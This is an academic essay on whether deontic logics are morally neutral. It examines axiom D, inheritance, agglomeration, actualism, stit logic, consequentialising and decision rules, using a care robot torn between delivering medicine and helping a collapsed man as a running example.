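Researchers have built Kantian, Gewirthian and consequentialist systems in deontic logics, but a logic that is compatible with several theories may still rule out others. The weak fixing claim is that a logic rules out some ethical theory that people seriously hold. We can test this claim by looking for theorems that contradict such a theory.

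### The demand for neutrality

In 1973 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected to founding deontic logic on the axiological thesis. According to this thesis, we ought to do something if and only if it is better overall, as measured by some scale of values. Logics that derive duties from a ranking of worlds or outcomes rely on something like it. Innala (2000), in *On the Non-Neutrality of Deontic Logic*, restates the objection as two arguments. The first concerns metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true:

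1. It is a tenable ethical position that some moral conflicts cannot be resolved.
2. The axiological thesis rules out such conflicts.
3. Theses of metaethics do not rule out tenable ethical positions.
4. Therefore, the axiological thesis is not a thesis of metaethics.

The second argument starts from that conclusion:

1. The axiological thesis does not belong to metaethics.
2. Only theses that belong to metaethics may serve as foundations for deontic logic.
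3. Therefore, the axiological thesis may not serve as a foundation for it.

The first argument's first premise is modest, since it requires only that a reasonable person could believe in unresolvable conflicts, not that there are any. The second premise also looks right. If helping Ben is better than continuing to Ana, the robot ought to help, and if the two are equally good, neither is obligatory by itself. The other two premises are controversial. Together they imply that a deontic logic must not rest on anything that rules out a tenable ethical position. Van Fraassen had published a logic based on a ranking only a year earlier, and accepted that such a logic might be interesting as a special subject.

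Innala reports that Geoffrey Sayre-McCord reached a similar conclusion in 1986 by examining what the theorems of deontic logic imply. If one theorem is that duties never conflict, then whatever values or norms they supply, everyone who uses the logic has to accept that moral claim, which some philosophers deny.

Leaving a principle out of a deontic logic is less partisan than including it. Innala's example is a Kantian formula which says that if one person has an obligation at one time, everyone has it at all times under the same condition. Some utilitarians reject this formula because they think what each person ought to do depends on that person's particular situation. Making it a theorem excludes those utilitarians, while leaving it out excludes nobody, since a Kantian can add it as an axiom.

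### Is any logic neutral?

Innala replies to van Fraassen that the demand is too strong, because many kinds of philosophical logic fail to meet it. One example is quantified modal logic, which combines "necessarily" with "all" and "some". A survey Innala cites covers eleven competing systems, some of which include the Barcan formula (if everything necessarily has a property, then necessarily everything has it). The formula holds only if nothing could have existed besides the things that do exist, which is a substantial claim about reality. A logic of time may also have to include an assumption about whether time is continuous or comes in discrete steps. Even classical logic rules out true contradictions, which a few philosophers accept.

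We must therefore either abandon many useful logics or stop demanding neutrality, and Innala prefers the second option. This is a good defence of deontic logic as a branch of logic, but it concedes the weak fixing claim, because Innala accepts that no deontic logic is neutral among all tenable moral theories and denies only that this is a fault. The lack of neutrality is still a problem for a designer who hoped to leave the choice of moral theory to the user, even if designers of logics of time face a similar problem.

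Innala also points out that if we can prove a general thesis about obligation in one deontic logic but not in another, we can probably conclude only that the first logic presupposes it. This affects robots of the kind Bringsjord and colleagues proposed, which perform only actions they can prove permissible, because such proofs are only as reliable as the moral assumptions in the logic.

### Axiom D and moral dilemmas

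Axiom D, Op → ¬O¬p, is an obvious candidate for a theorem that is not morally neutral. Van Fraassen, in *The Logic of Conditional Obligation*, traces the minimal deontic logic, also called D, to the idea that something ought to be the case if and only if it is the case in every ideal situation. Someone who believes in genuine dilemmas can reply that some situations have no ideal resolution, because every option wrongs somebody.

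By itself, D rules out only a duty to do something combined with a duty not to do it. The robot's duty to deliver the medicine and its duty to help Ben contradict D only if the duty to help implies a duty not to deliver, since helping makes delivery impossible. That implication relies on inheritance, the principle that if p entails q, then Op entails Oq. The theorem O(a ∧ b) → Oa is a special case of inheritance.

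Dropping D is not enough to make room for dilemmas. Innala retells an argument by Richard Routley and Val Plumwood, who believed in dilemmas and wanted a logic that could represent them:

1. Suppose that p is obligatory and ¬p is obligatory.
2. By agglomeration, the principle that Op and Oq together entail O(p ∧ q), the contradiction p ∧ ¬p is obligatory.
3. This contradiction is logically equivalent to p ∧ ¬p ∧ q, where q can be any sentence, so p ∧ ¬p ∧ q is obligatory too.
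4. By inheritance, q is obligatory.

A robot facing a single dilemma would therefore have a duty to do everything, including tripping a passer-by. Routley and Plumwood responded by no longer allowing logically equivalent sentences to be substituted for each other inside O, and by allowing models with worlds where contradictions are true.

Innala, who rejects both dilemmas and true contradictions, thinks such a radical change is unnecessary. If we attach a person and a time to each obligation, the argument shows only that this robot has every duty at this moment. Innala considers that a good description of a situation with no way to act morally. But most people who believe in dilemmas would say that leaving Ana without her medicine is still much better than tripping a stranger, and a logic in which both acts are equally obligatory and forbidden cannot express this.

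A simpler solution is to give up agglomeration, as the conflict account in prioritised default logic does. But agglomeration is useful when duties don't conflict. If the robot ought to bring Ana's medicine and ought to bring her prescription, we would like to conclude that it ought to bring both.

### The wedding invitation

Inheritance looks harmless, but it conflicts with a common form of consequentialism. Nair explains why using an example from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman. A man receives an invitation to his former girlfriend's wedding. It would be best if he accepted and behaved well, and worst if he accepted and behaved badly. He could easily behave well, but if he accepted, he would in fact behave badly. If he declines, he does no harm. We can use the values Nair assigns to these outcomes:

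| What the man does | What would happen | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts and behaves | The wedding goes well | 10 |
| Accepts | He goes and behaves badly | −5 |
| Declines | He stays at home | 2 |

*Possibilists* judge an act by the best outcome the agent could bring about if he did it, so they say that the man ought to accept. *Actualists* judge an act by what would happen if the agent did it. Accepting would lead to −5 and declining to 2, so they deny that he ought to accept. But they agree with possibilists that he ought to accept and behave, since this would lead to 10, which is better than what would happen otherwise. So actualists endorse O(accept ∧ behave) but reject O(accept), which violates inheritance.

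Standard act consequentialism is actualist in this sense. In standard deontic logic, if the man accepts and behaves in all the ideal worlds, he accepts in all of them, so he ought to accept. Choosing different ideal worlds wouldn't avoid this, because any selection that makes O(accept ∧ behave) true also makes O(accept) true. This is an instance of the weak fixing claim, and a surprising one, because a semantics based on the best worlds sounds consequentialist. Nair concludes that to show that a semantics fits a theory, we have to check its structural consequences as well as give it a plausible interpretation.

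Deontic stit logic has trouble with actualism too. Accepting could lead to a history worth 10 or one worth −5, while declining guarantees 2. Neither choice dominates the other, so under the dominance ought the man isn't obliged to accept or to decline. He isn't even obliged to avoid accepting and then misbehaving. Horty also defined an ought for strategies, which are plans that cover choices at several moments. The best strategy is to accept and then behave, so the man ought to accept, as possibilists think. Horty acknowledged that the theory has no obvious way to accommodate actualist reasoning.

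Other logicians have designed logics that do. In Lou Goble's logic, p is obligatory if the worlds most like ours in which p is true are all better than the worlds most like ours in which p is false. In the world most like ours in which the man accepts, he misbehaves, so accepting is not obligatory. But declining is obligatory, and so is the combination of accepting and behaving. Goble's logic therefore allows duties that the man cannot fulfil together, so it lacks agglomeration as well as inheritance.

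Sven Ove Hansson's logic uses a fixed threshold, on which p is obligatory if ¬p is no better than the threshold. We can place declining above the threshold and failing to both accept and behave below it, which gives the actualist verdict. If we also assume that "p or q" is never worse than both p and q, then a duty to do two things together implies that at least one of them is a duty on its own. Goble's logic does not have this theorem. Nair suggests that Goble's logic fits standard consequentialism, while Hansson's is closer to theories on which an act is permissible if its outcome is good enough.

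These logics show that an actualist can reason coherently, but not that actualism is true. Nair describes a defence of something like inheritance that originated with the philosopher Holly Smith. On this defence, inheritance holds whether or not the man would behave if he now formed the intention to accept and behave. If he would, his bad behaviour is under his control and doesn't excuse him from accepting. If he wouldn't, he can't now bring it about that he accepts and behaves, so it isn't true that he ought to do both.

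A robot can face the same problem when it divides a duty into parts. Suppose it ought to lift Ben and hold him steady, but would in fact drop him. A logic with inheritance yields a separate duty to lift Ben, and a program that acted on that duty alone would injure him.

### Three consequentialist theories and their logics

So far we have taken a logic and asked which theories it excludes. We can also start with an ethical theory and ask which inferences it makes valid. Nair, in *Three Forms of Actualist Direct Consequentialism*, does this for three theories that differ only in how they compare an act's outcome with others:

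- Bentham's version, on one disputed interpretation: an act is obligatory if its outcome is better than the outcome of not doing it.
- Moore's version: an act is obligatory if its outcome is better than that of every alternative, meaning every available act that the agent can't combine with it.
- A recent version: an act is permitted if its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative.

Nair also assumes that an act is obligatory if and only if its omission is not permitted. The example in the paper is a professor who ought to accept an invitation to review a book and write the review, but who would never get round to writing it. This has the same structure as the wedding invitation, so the results carry over:

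| | Bentham | Moore | Recent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting and behaving | Obligatory | Obligatory | Obligatory |
| Accepting | Not obligatory | Not obligatory | Obligatory |
| Declining | Obligatory | Not obligatory | Obligatory |
| Is inheritance valid? | No | No | No |
| Is agglomeration valid? | No | Yes | No |
| Can the agent always fulfil any two duties together? | No | Yes | No |
| Is axiom D valid? | Yes | Yes | No |

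The recent version has strange results. The man is not permitted to accept, because declining has a better outcome, and he is not permitted to decline, because accepting and behaving has a better outcome still. He is therefore obligated both to accept and to decline. Inheritance also fails. He ought to decline, and declining rules out accepting and behaving, yet he is permitted to accept and behave.

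All three theories rank the outcomes the same way and agree on what would happen, so the differences in the table come entirely from how they define "obligatory" and "permitted". A designer who follows Moore can use a logic with agglomeration, but one who follows Bentham can't. The table also complicates van Fraassen's premise that the axiological thesis rules out unresolvable conflicts. In Bentham's version, the man has a duty to decline and a duty to accept and behave, and he can't fulfil both. The premise still holds only because this conflict can be resolved, since 10 is better than 2.

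Nair finds agglomeration plausible and thinks its validity counts in favour of Moore's version. This uses logic to choose between ethical theories, which a strict defender of neutrality would not allow. But Nair also finds inheritance plausible, and all three theories have to reject it, which Nair counts against them.

### Values that cannot be compared

A ranking of outcomes is complete if, for any two, one is better or they are equally good. Some philosophers think certain values can't be compared this way. For Sartre's student, joining the Free French may not be better than staying with his mother, worse, or exactly as good. Innala proposes to treat such options as equal, so that the student ought to do one or the other and may choose which.

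But making one option slightly worse can settle the choice between equal options without settling it between incomparable ones. Suppose the student could stay and cook his mother's dinner, or stay and not cook, which is slightly worse. If joining were exactly as good as staying and cooking, it would be better than staying and not cooking. If joining and staying are incomparable, joining need not be better than staying and not cooking.

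This difference can show up in a logic's theorems. Suppose that "if q, then p is obligatory" is true when p holds in all the best q-worlds, meaning those to which no other q-world is preferable. Staying without cooking is worse than staying and cooking, so the student ought to join or cook. He is permitted not to cook, since he may join instead. If the ranking is complete and transitive, it follows that if he doesn't cook, he ought to join the Free French. In general, such a ranking lets us infer "if q, then r is obligatory" from "r is obligatory" and "q is permitted". Someone who believes in incomparable values should reject this inference, because joining may be no better than staying without cooking.

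Other logics leave open whether all values are comparable. Horty's models assign a number to every history, which makes all histories comparable. But if agents have finitely many choices, all of Murakami's axioms for the dominance ought still hold when some histories are incomparable, because there is always at least one choice that no other strictly dominates. The theorems of this logic therefore do not rule out incomparable values, even though its models do. Goble's ranking can also be incomplete, whereas Nair presents Hansson's as complete.

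### Ten readings of "ought implies can"

Horty's logic includes the principle that an agent can do whatever it ought to do. Van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, identify ten versions of this principle in the philosophical literature. If we write OᵢA for "it ought to be the case for agent i that A", three of them are:

- Logical possibility: OᵢA → ¬Oᵢ¬A. An agent's obligations must not contradict each other.
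- Ability: OᵢA → ◇[i]A. The agent must have a choice that guarantees A.
- Control: OᵢA → (◇[i]A ∧ ◇[i]¬A). The agent must have a choice that guarantees A and another that guarantees its opposite.

The first is axiom D applied to a single agent. It is very weak, because it would allow someone to be obligated to bring about an eclipse of the moon. The ability reading excludes this, and is the one that follows from Horty's theory.

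The control reading is much stronger. The robot can guarantee that Ben gets help by helping him, but it can't guarantee that he gets no help, because the passer-by may call an ambulance. On this reading, the robot can't have an obligation that Ben gets help, although it can have an obligation to help him itself. Van Berkel and Lyon apply the principle only to a special kind of obligation, defined as one whose opposite the agent can guarantee. They need a restriction like this because their logic, like standard deontic logic, makes all logical truths obligatory, and no agent can make a logical truth false.

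In their framework, anyone who accepts the ability reading must also accept the logical possibility reading, and so reject dilemmas. But this result depends on agglomeration. If an agent ought to see to A and ought to see to ¬A, then by agglomeration it ought to see to a contradiction, which no choice can guarantee. Without agglomeration, we can test each duty separately. The robot can deliver the medicine and it can help Ben, so each duty satisfies "ought implies can". Someone who believes in dilemmas can therefore consistently accept that principle, but not in this logic.

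Some philosophers find even the ability reading too strong. Suppose a debtor has gambled away the money due today. If we think the debtor still ought to repay it, we can instead adopt the principle OᵢA → Oᵢ◇[i]A, which requires only that the debtor ought to be able to repay. This principle neither implies the ability reading nor follows from it.

Van Berkel and Lyon had to change the semantics of deontic stit logic to separate these positions. The usual version ranks only the histories that are open at the present moment, so whatever is ideal is automatically possible. They replace the ranking with a set of ideal worlds, which may lie outside the present moment, and add conditions on these worlds to obtain the different readings. Together, the resulting logics accommodate more ethical positions than any one of them does, but a designer still has to choose one.

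### Two answers to the neutrality thesis

Nair compares the neutrality thesis to a dispute about first-order logic, which has a theorem that something exists. Some philosophers accept that something exists but object to the theorem because they think science should settle the matter. Similarly, someone could accept inheritance and still object to a logic that has it as a theorem.

One argument for neutrality is based on meaning. If logical truths hold purely because of what words like "ought" and "and" mean, then competent, clear-headed speakers should not deny them. Actualist philosophers are competent speakers who deny inheritance, so inheritance isn't a logical truth.

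Nair first suggests a compromise, in which we reserve the word "logic" for neutral systems and call the others formal theories of obligation. These theories may then favour some moral positions over others, but they lose any special authority and must be weighed against moral philosophers' arguments. This settles the dispute about the word, but a robot would derive the same duties from the system whatever we called it.

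The second answer, which Nair prefers but does not claim to have proved, rejects the idea that there are truths no competent, clear-headed person would deny. A deontic logic can then be a logic in the strictest sense and still be wrong about morality. The wedding case counts as evidence against inheritance, and the simplicity and explanatory power of a logic with inheritance count as evidence against actualism. On either answer, a designer can't justify a robot's duty merely by pointing out that it follows from a theorem.

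### Does a weaker logic restore neutrality?

If theorems exclude ethical positions, a logic with fewer theorems should exclude fewer. Bengt Hansson argued in 1969 that deontic logic could be a neutral tool if we used it only to describe norms. Op would then mean something like "an authority has made p obligatory". Innala objects that this leaves almost no theorems. An authority may have required a and b together without requiring a separately, or may have forgotten an old law and required the opposite in a new one. The logic would risk becoming ordinary propositional logic, with no principles of its own about obligation.

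In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) deliberately design a logic almost this weak. They start from Chellas's minimal deontic logic, which includes inheritance but allows conflicts because it lacks agglomeration. They then restrict O ("obligatory") and F ("forbidden") to atomic contents, such as "deliver", and other simple norms, so the language has no formulas such as O(a ∧ b) or O(a ∨ b). The idea comes from Mīmāṃsā, a Sanskrit philosophical school that understood each command as having a single goal.

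In this fragment, no simple norm implies a different one. The notorious inference from "you ought to mail the letter" to "you ought to mail it or burn it" disappears, because we can't write its conclusion. An act can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. Reasoning about obligation reduces to propositional logic, as Innala feared, but Engesser and Ciabattoni see this as an advantage because it makes the logic easy to compute with.

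They then add conditional norms and detachment, so a norm creates a plain obligation whenever its condition holds. A follower of Ross can accept this only if "obligatory" means a prima facie duty. The robot derives a duty to deliver from the promise and a duty to help from Ben's collapse, even if one is far more pressing.

The logic also makes some of the positions it no longer excludes hard to express. Engesser and Ciabattoni recommend writing Oa ∧ Ob in place of O(a ∧ b). For the wedding guest, this gives separate duties to accept and to behave, and the actualist denies the first. The translation thus brings inheritance back, although it is no longer a theorem. A designer can avoid this by introducing a new atomic act, "accept-and-behave", and stating as a fact that the man does it exactly when he accepts and behaves. The actualist's verdict is then consistent, but the designer has to notice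 the problem first. The robot's duty to deliver or help would also need a new atomic act.

The logic is not neutral in metaethics either. Its norms are formulas that can be true or false, whereas non-cognitivists deny that moral judgements have truth values. Innala thinks that no deontic logic can be neutral on this question, since it must either give ought-statements truth values or not.

Above all, such a weak logic gives the robot two duties and no guidance on which to fulfil. Engesser and Ciabattoni leave this to a separate procedure, which gives every norm a positive whole-number weight and has the agent minimise the total weight of the norms it violates. If the promise has weight 1 and the rescue has weight 2, the robot helps Ben. If helping Ben would mean breaking ten such promises, the robot keeps its promises, because their total weight is 10 and the rescue's is only 2.

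They describe this as a "sort of utilitarian perspective", and the procedure commits the user to more than the logic does. It treats all violations as comparable and adds up their weights, so it cannot represent incomparable values. A Kantian could give one duty a greater weight than all the others combined, but if two such duties conflicted, the procedure would still have to compare them.

The procedure also makes an assumption about risk, because it judges each action by its worst case. In one of their examples, a self-driving car ought to move right for an approaching emergency vehicle, with weight 1, and ought not to move right if there is a cyclist there, with weight 2. The car doesn't know whether there is a cyclist. In the worst case, moving right violates an obligation of weight 2 and staying put violates one of weight 1, so the car stays put however unlikely a cyclist is. If the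 procedure minimised the expected weight of violations instead, the car would move right whenever the probability of a cyclist was below one half.

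## Does a semantics of best outcomes commit a logic to consequentialism?

Engesser and Ciabattoni's agent minimises the total weight of the norms it violates, which resembles a utilitarian calculation although nobody's welfare enters into it. Other deontic logics also explain "ought" through a ranking, and this invites a short argument:

1. In the ranking semantics for standard deontic logic, an agent ought to do something if and only if the agent does it in all the best available outcomes.
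2. Consequentialism is the view that agents ought to bring about the best available outcome.
3. Therefore, anyone who uses this logic accepts consequentialism.

The argument works only if "best" means the same thing in both premises. A consequentialist uses the word to mean that the consequences are good. In the semantics, the best outcomes are those at the top of a ranking, and the ranking can measure anything.

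### What a ranking can measure

Carr's *Deontic Modals Without Decision Theory* sets out the linguist Angelika Kratzer's well-known account of words like "ought". The account starts with a set of ideals, such as "the robot keeps its promise". One world is at least as good as another if it satisfies every ideal that the other satisfies. Something ought to be the case if it is the case in all the best available worlds, meaning those for which there is no better available world. The ideals may concern welfare, but they could also be laws or orders.

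For the robot, the same truth condition gives different duties under different rankings:

| What makes a world better | Best worlds | What the robot ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| A higher value in the designer's table | The robot continues and the passer-by calls an ambulance | Continue to Ana |
| Fewer broken rules, where the rules are to keep promises and to help people who have collapsed | All four, since the robot breaks one rule in each | Continue or help |
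| Fewer failures by the robot to help people in need | The two in which the robot helps | Help Ben |

Only the ranking by the designer's values is consequentialist in the usual sense, and only if those values measure how good the outcomes are. Someone who thinks the duty to rescue overrides promises could use the ranking by failures to help, even if doing so led to less welfare overall.

### Stit logic without utilities

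Horty's dominance ought compares choices by the values of histories, so it seems more closely tied to utilitarianism. Van Berkel and Lyon show that its theorems are not. They added operators for the past and the future to Murakami's logic and gave the result a semantics with no values at all. Their models consist of worlds, which they group into moments, and each agent's choices divide up the worlds at a moment. Each agent also has a set of ideal worlds, and ⊙[i]A is true if A is true in all of agent i's ideal worlds. These sets must meet four conditions:

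- An agent's ideal worlds at a moment all belong to that moment.
- They are the same from the standpoint of every world at that moment.
- Every agent has at least one choice that leaves only ideal worlds open.
- No choice contains both ideal and non-ideal worlds.

In effect, the designer marks some of each agent's choices as ideal. The reason could be that they maximise welfare, keep a promise or obey an order.

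To turn such a model into a utilitarian one, van Berkel and Lyon remove the sets of ideal worlds and give each world a number instead. The numbers must satisfy three conditions:

1. Given the other agents' choices, an agent's ideal worlds have at least as high a value as its non-ideal ones.
2. Given the other agents' choices, all of an agent's ideal worlds have the same value.
3. Worlds that are ideal for every agent have a higher value than all other worlds at that moment.

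The simplest way to do this is to assign 1 to the worlds that are ideal for everyone and 0 to the rest. Suppose the robot's designer believes that promises are absolute, so continuing is the robot's only ideal choice. The passer-by has no duties, so either choice is ideal for them. The worlds in which the robot continues then get 1, including the one in which nobody helps Ben, and the others get 0. Continuing dominates helping, so the robot ought to continue under Horty's definition too. These numbers are called utilities, but they only represent whether everyone did their duty.

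Van Berkel and Lyon prove that this change preserves every formula's truth value at each world, so a formula that fails in some model without utilities also fails in a utilitarian one. For the other direction, they prove that every formula valid in the models without utilities follows from the axioms, and that everything that follows from the axioms holds in all the utilitarian models. Both kinds of model therefore give exactly the same theorems, and we could not tell from the theorems a robot used whether its designer had welfare or duties in mind. Lyon and van Berkel leave utilities out of their later work, which makes their proof procedure easier to build.

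The theorems match with or without utilities, but individual models can differ in a way that no single formula shows. In Murakami's whole-number example, where bigger is always better, the agent ought to pick a number above n, for every n. No number satisfies all these duties, so there is no ideal world, which a model without utilities would need.

The models without utilities are neutral about what makes a choice ideal, but they require that every agent always has an ideal choice, which excludes moral dilemmas. Since agents choose independently, it also follows that all of them can always do their duty together.

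### When every history is worth 0 or 1

The values affect which duties hold in a particular model, but not which theorems the logic has. Van Berkel and Lyon found that using only the values 0 and 1 causes problems if they are assigned to whole histories, as in Horty's models, and so stay the same as time passes.

Suppose that the robot ought to help Ben and the passer-by ought to call an ambulance, and that every history on which either of them fails has the value 0. If the robot walks past Ben, all the histories still open have the value 0, so from then on no choice is better than another. The robot has no duty to turn back or phone a doctor. Its only remaining obligations are to see to things that are already settled, so it can't violate any of them.

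Two other patterns are possible when two agents each have two choices and a duty they could violate. In one, all later duties become empty in this way if at least one agent does its duty. In the other, later duties can be non-empty only if exactly one agent does its duty. None of the three patterns allows the obligations that should arise after a violation. Using a scale with more values or assigning 0 and 1 afresh at each moment can avoid the problem.

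### One killing to prevent five

If numbers can record duties, perhaps every moral theory can be represented as maximising something. Philosophers call representing a theory this way consequentialising. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) quotes James Dreier's recipe, which builds into the consequences whatever features of an act are relevant according to the theory. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the prohibition is absolute, this consequence outweighs all others. Dreier and Douglas Portmore have argued that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist equivalent. Part of Dreier's motive is that opponents of consequentialism otherwise seem to hold the paradoxical view that we must sometimes do less good than we could.

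Constraints are a difficult case for this project. Suppose a gunman will kill five people unless the robot kills one other person, and we believe the robot must not kill even to prevent more killings.

| | Killings by the robot | Killings by the gunman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot kills one person | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot refrains | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An agent-neutral ranking is the same for everyone. If it ranks outcomes by the total number of killings, the robot ought to kill one person to prevent the gunman from killing five. This is true even if killing is ranked worse than any other consequence, since five killings are still worse than one. Ranking the outcome with five killings higher would change what the robot ought to do, but it would also mean that the gunman ought to kill five people if faced with the same two outcomes.

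For stit logic, Bartha proposed agent-relative rankings, which can differ between agents. If the robot's ranking counts only the robot's killings, the robot ought to refrain. Likewise, if the gunman's ranking counts only the gunman's killings, the gunman ought to choose the outcome without them.

Even a ranking that depends on the agent doesn't fully capture the constraint against killing. Suppose the robot has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless it kills one person now. To minimise its own killings, it would have to kill that person. If we think it must not, its ranking has to depend on the time as well as the agent, so that killing one person now is worse than five deaths from its earlier acts.

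Van Berkel and Lyon's utilities are the same for all agents, yet they can represent the constraint. Suppose the robot's ideal choice is to refrain and the gunman's is to give up the threat. The world in which both make their ideal choices gets 1 and every other world gets 0. Refraining does better than killing if the gunman gives up, and equally well if he doesn't, so the robot ought to refrain. Once it is settled that the gunman will shoot, the new moment has its own utilities, and refraining gets 1 even though five people will die.

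This is possible because the value of an outcome can depend on which choices are still open. Agents in stit logic also choose independently, so the robot and the gunman never face a choice between the same two worlds at the same moment.

### Brown's limits

Brown denies that every theory can be consequentialised. On Brown's definition, a theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds, the same for all agents and situations, whose highest available worlds are always the permissible ones. Brown proves that a theory is consequentialist in this sense if and only if it meets three conditions:

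- *Agent neutrality*: any two agents who face the same options may choose the same ones.
- *No moral dilemmas*: at least one option is always permissible.
- *Dominance* (unrelated to Horty's): if x is permissible and y is not in some situation where both are available, then y is never permissible when x is available.

Brown constructs the ranking from choices between two options. If x is permissible when only x and y are available, x is at least as good as y. If there are no dilemmas, he can compare any two options this way. Adding dominance makes the ranking transitive, and agent neutrality makes it the same for everyone.

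The constraint on killing violates agent neutrality. Brown's proof assumes that different agents could face the same options, even options they could never actually choose between. Brown concedes that agent neutrality might not exclude anything if the theory is limited to realistic choices.

Brown also considers ranking pairs of a world and an agent, which would let the robot and the gunman both maximise "respect for rights", much as two runners can both aim to win the same race. But no choice depends on how one agent's outcome compares with another's. We could change those comparisons without changing anybody's duties, so many rankings fit the duties equally well and no single one is the good that everyone ought to maximise. This matters if consequentialism requires a unique ranking, but a robot's designer needs only the robot's own ranking.

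Other philosophers question whether constraints require agent-relative value. Dougherty (2011) argues in *Agent-neutral deontology* that deontology has agent-neutral versions. In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard argues against Brown and others that agent-neutral consequentialism is consistent with constraints.

Brown's dominance condition excludes satisficing utilitarianism, which permits any option with at least 0.8 times as much total well-being as every alternative. If the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, the agent may choose 120 or 100 but not 80. If they are worth 100, 80 and 60, the agent may choose 80, even though 100 is still available.

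The theorems of a deontic logic can exclude satisficing too. Suppose a satisficer may choose any option worth at least 0.8 times the best one available, and "if q, then p is obligatory" means that p is obligatory when only the q-options are available. With options worth 120, 100 and 80, the satisficer ought to choose 120 or 100, and is permitted not to choose 120. In a logic with a complete and transitive ranking, it follows that the satisficer ought to choose 100 if the option worth 120 is not available. But the satisficer may also choose 80 in that case, because 80 is 0.8 times 100.

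A semantics with one fixed, complete ranking therefore isn't neutral. It excludes some satisficing theories and the unresolvable conflicts that van Fraassen wanted to allow. But it requires only that permissible options be at the top of a ranking, which both a utilitarian and someone who ranks worlds by the number of broken rules can accept.

Consequentialising a theory may not make the theory itself consequentialist. Brown compares this to hiring somebody to paint your red house blue, who instead builds a blue copy of it and leaves your house red. On the consequentialiser's behalf, Brown replies by defining "the good" as whatever ought to be maximised. With this definition, the original theory already implies that its own ranking is a ranking of the good. But then saying that the robot ought to help Ben because helping is best explains nothing, since "best" already means "what the robot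 ought to choose".

### Ranking reasons instead of outcomes

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, use a format that includes a theory's explanations as well as its verdicts. They represent a moral theory by

- a function that picks out the morally relevant properties in each situation, and
- a relation that determines which sets of properties outweigh which others.

An option is permissible if its relevant properties at least weakly outweigh those of every available option.

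In the case of the robot and the gunman, a theory that requires minimising deaths needs only the property "n people die". A theory with the constraint also needs the property "the chooser kills somebody", and ranks any set of properties that includes it below any set that doesn't. Dietrich and List call a theory consequentialist only if all its relevant properties belong to the options themselves. Whether an option involves killing by the chooser depends on who is choosing, so they classify the constraint as non-consequentialist.

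Dietrich and List's format can also represent theories that no ranking of options can. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, it is rude to take the biggest piece of cake at a dinner party. You may take the medium or the small piece if there is also a big one, but only the small piece if the big one is gone. A ranking would have to place the medium piece both level with the small one and below it. Dietrich and List avoid this by treating politeness as a relevant property that depends on which other options are available.

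We could still rank the options by redescribing them, so that "a medium piece when there is a bigger one" and "a medium piece when there isn't a bigger one" are different options. Dietrich and List show that such redescriptions can turn any theory into a ranking. But if every option occurs in only one situation, the ranking merely repeats the theory's verdicts.

### A decision rule inside "ought"

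Even if a ranking does measure welfare, an agent that doesn't know which outcome will follow also needs a decision rule. Carr argues that the usual semantics for "ought" contains one without announcing it. In Carr's example, there is $10 in either envelope A or envelope B, you have no idea which, and there is $9 in envelope C. You want as much money as possible. These sentences all seem true:

- You should take C.
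- If the $10 is in A, you should take A.
- If the $10 is in B, you should take B.

If we rank worlds by how much money you get, you find the $10 in all the best worlds, so Kratzer's semantics implies that you should take A or B. If we rank them by the expected value of your choice, it implies that you should take C. But then "if the $10 is in A, you should take A" becomes false, because the if-clause removes the worlds where the money is in B without changing the ranking of the rest.

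The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani and two colleagues proposed ranking options by which ideals they guarantee. C guarantees $9, while A and B guarantee nothing, so you should take C. If you know that the $10 is in A, then A guarantees $10 and you should take it. All three sentences come out true. Carr then supposes that you are 97% confident that the $10 is in A. A now has an expected value of $9.70, but it guarantees nothing, so on this semantics you should still take C.

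Even if the designer's values are fixed, the robot's duties also depend on the decision rule. The robot should continue if actions are judged only by their best case, and help if they are judged only by their worst case. If they are judged by expected value, either could be right, depending on how likely the passer-by is to call. A utilitarian who cared only about total welfare would still have to choose between these rules.

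Carr concludes that the decision rule should come from the context, not from the meaning of "ought". Cariani (2016), in *Deontic Modals and Probabilities*, also wants the semantics to be neutral. If a coherent theory of what to do implies several ought-sentences, the semantics should make them consistent. This counts against defining "ought" by expected value. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the passer-by will call, so continuing has the higher expected value. A cautious person who says that the robot ought to help Ben anyway may be wrong, but isn't misusing "ought".

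In reply to part of Carr's argument, however, Cariani points out that a semantics that selects the best worlds does not automatically recommend the act with the best possible outcome, because the ranking may already take risk into account. To show that a semantics isn't neutral, we need a coherent theory that it excludes. Kratzer's semantics excludes one such theory, the maximising of expected value, which implies all three sentences about the envelopes.

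Charlow (2018), in *Decision-theoretic relativity in deontic modality*, finds neutrality well motivated but thinks it leads to paradoxical problems. Charlow's solution is a form of expressivism, roughly the view that ought-claims express attitudes instead of describing facts.

A related problem is whose information determines what an agent ought to do. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) illustrates this with the trapped miners. You conclude that you ought to block neither shaft, but an adviser who knows more says, "No, you ought to block shaft A." Similarly, a dispatcher who could see an ambulance approaching might correct the robot's belief that it ought to help Ben. If "the robot ought to" always meant "the robot ought to, given what the robot knows", the dispatcher's correction would be false.

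Designers can build a decision rule into a robot's "ought", even if this departs from ordinary English, and the robot needs some rule to act. But the people who write the robot's norms and read its reports will probably understand the word in its ordinary sense. They may take "the robot ought to help Ben" as a judgement about Ben's need, when it follows from a rule about worst cases.

### Same verdicts, different reasons

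Two moral theories can agree on what is permissible in every situation and still disagree about why. Dietrich and List compare this to scientific theories that fit the same observations. Some philosophers of science think the choice between such theories matters little, and Dreier takes a similar view in ethics. Portmore disagrees because he thinks a moral theory is supposed to specify what makes acts right.

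If two theories agree in every situation, replacing one with the other won't change what a machine does. But a designer can test only a limited number of situations, and theories that agree in all of them may disagree elsewhere. A robot that minimises its own killings and one that never kills both refuse the gunman's demand, and they act differently only in a case like that of the bomb.

Reasons also matter when somebody changes the system. Dietrich and List show that egoism can be represented in two ways. In one, the relevant property depends on who is choosing, so it is Ana's welfare when Ana chooses and Ben's when Ben does. In the other, it is always "the chooser's welfare". A company that wanted each of its robots to protect its own cargo could use either representation, and its existing robots would behave the same. If the company bought another robot, somebody would have to add a property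 for it under the first representation, but under the second, "the chooser's cargo is safe" would already cover it.

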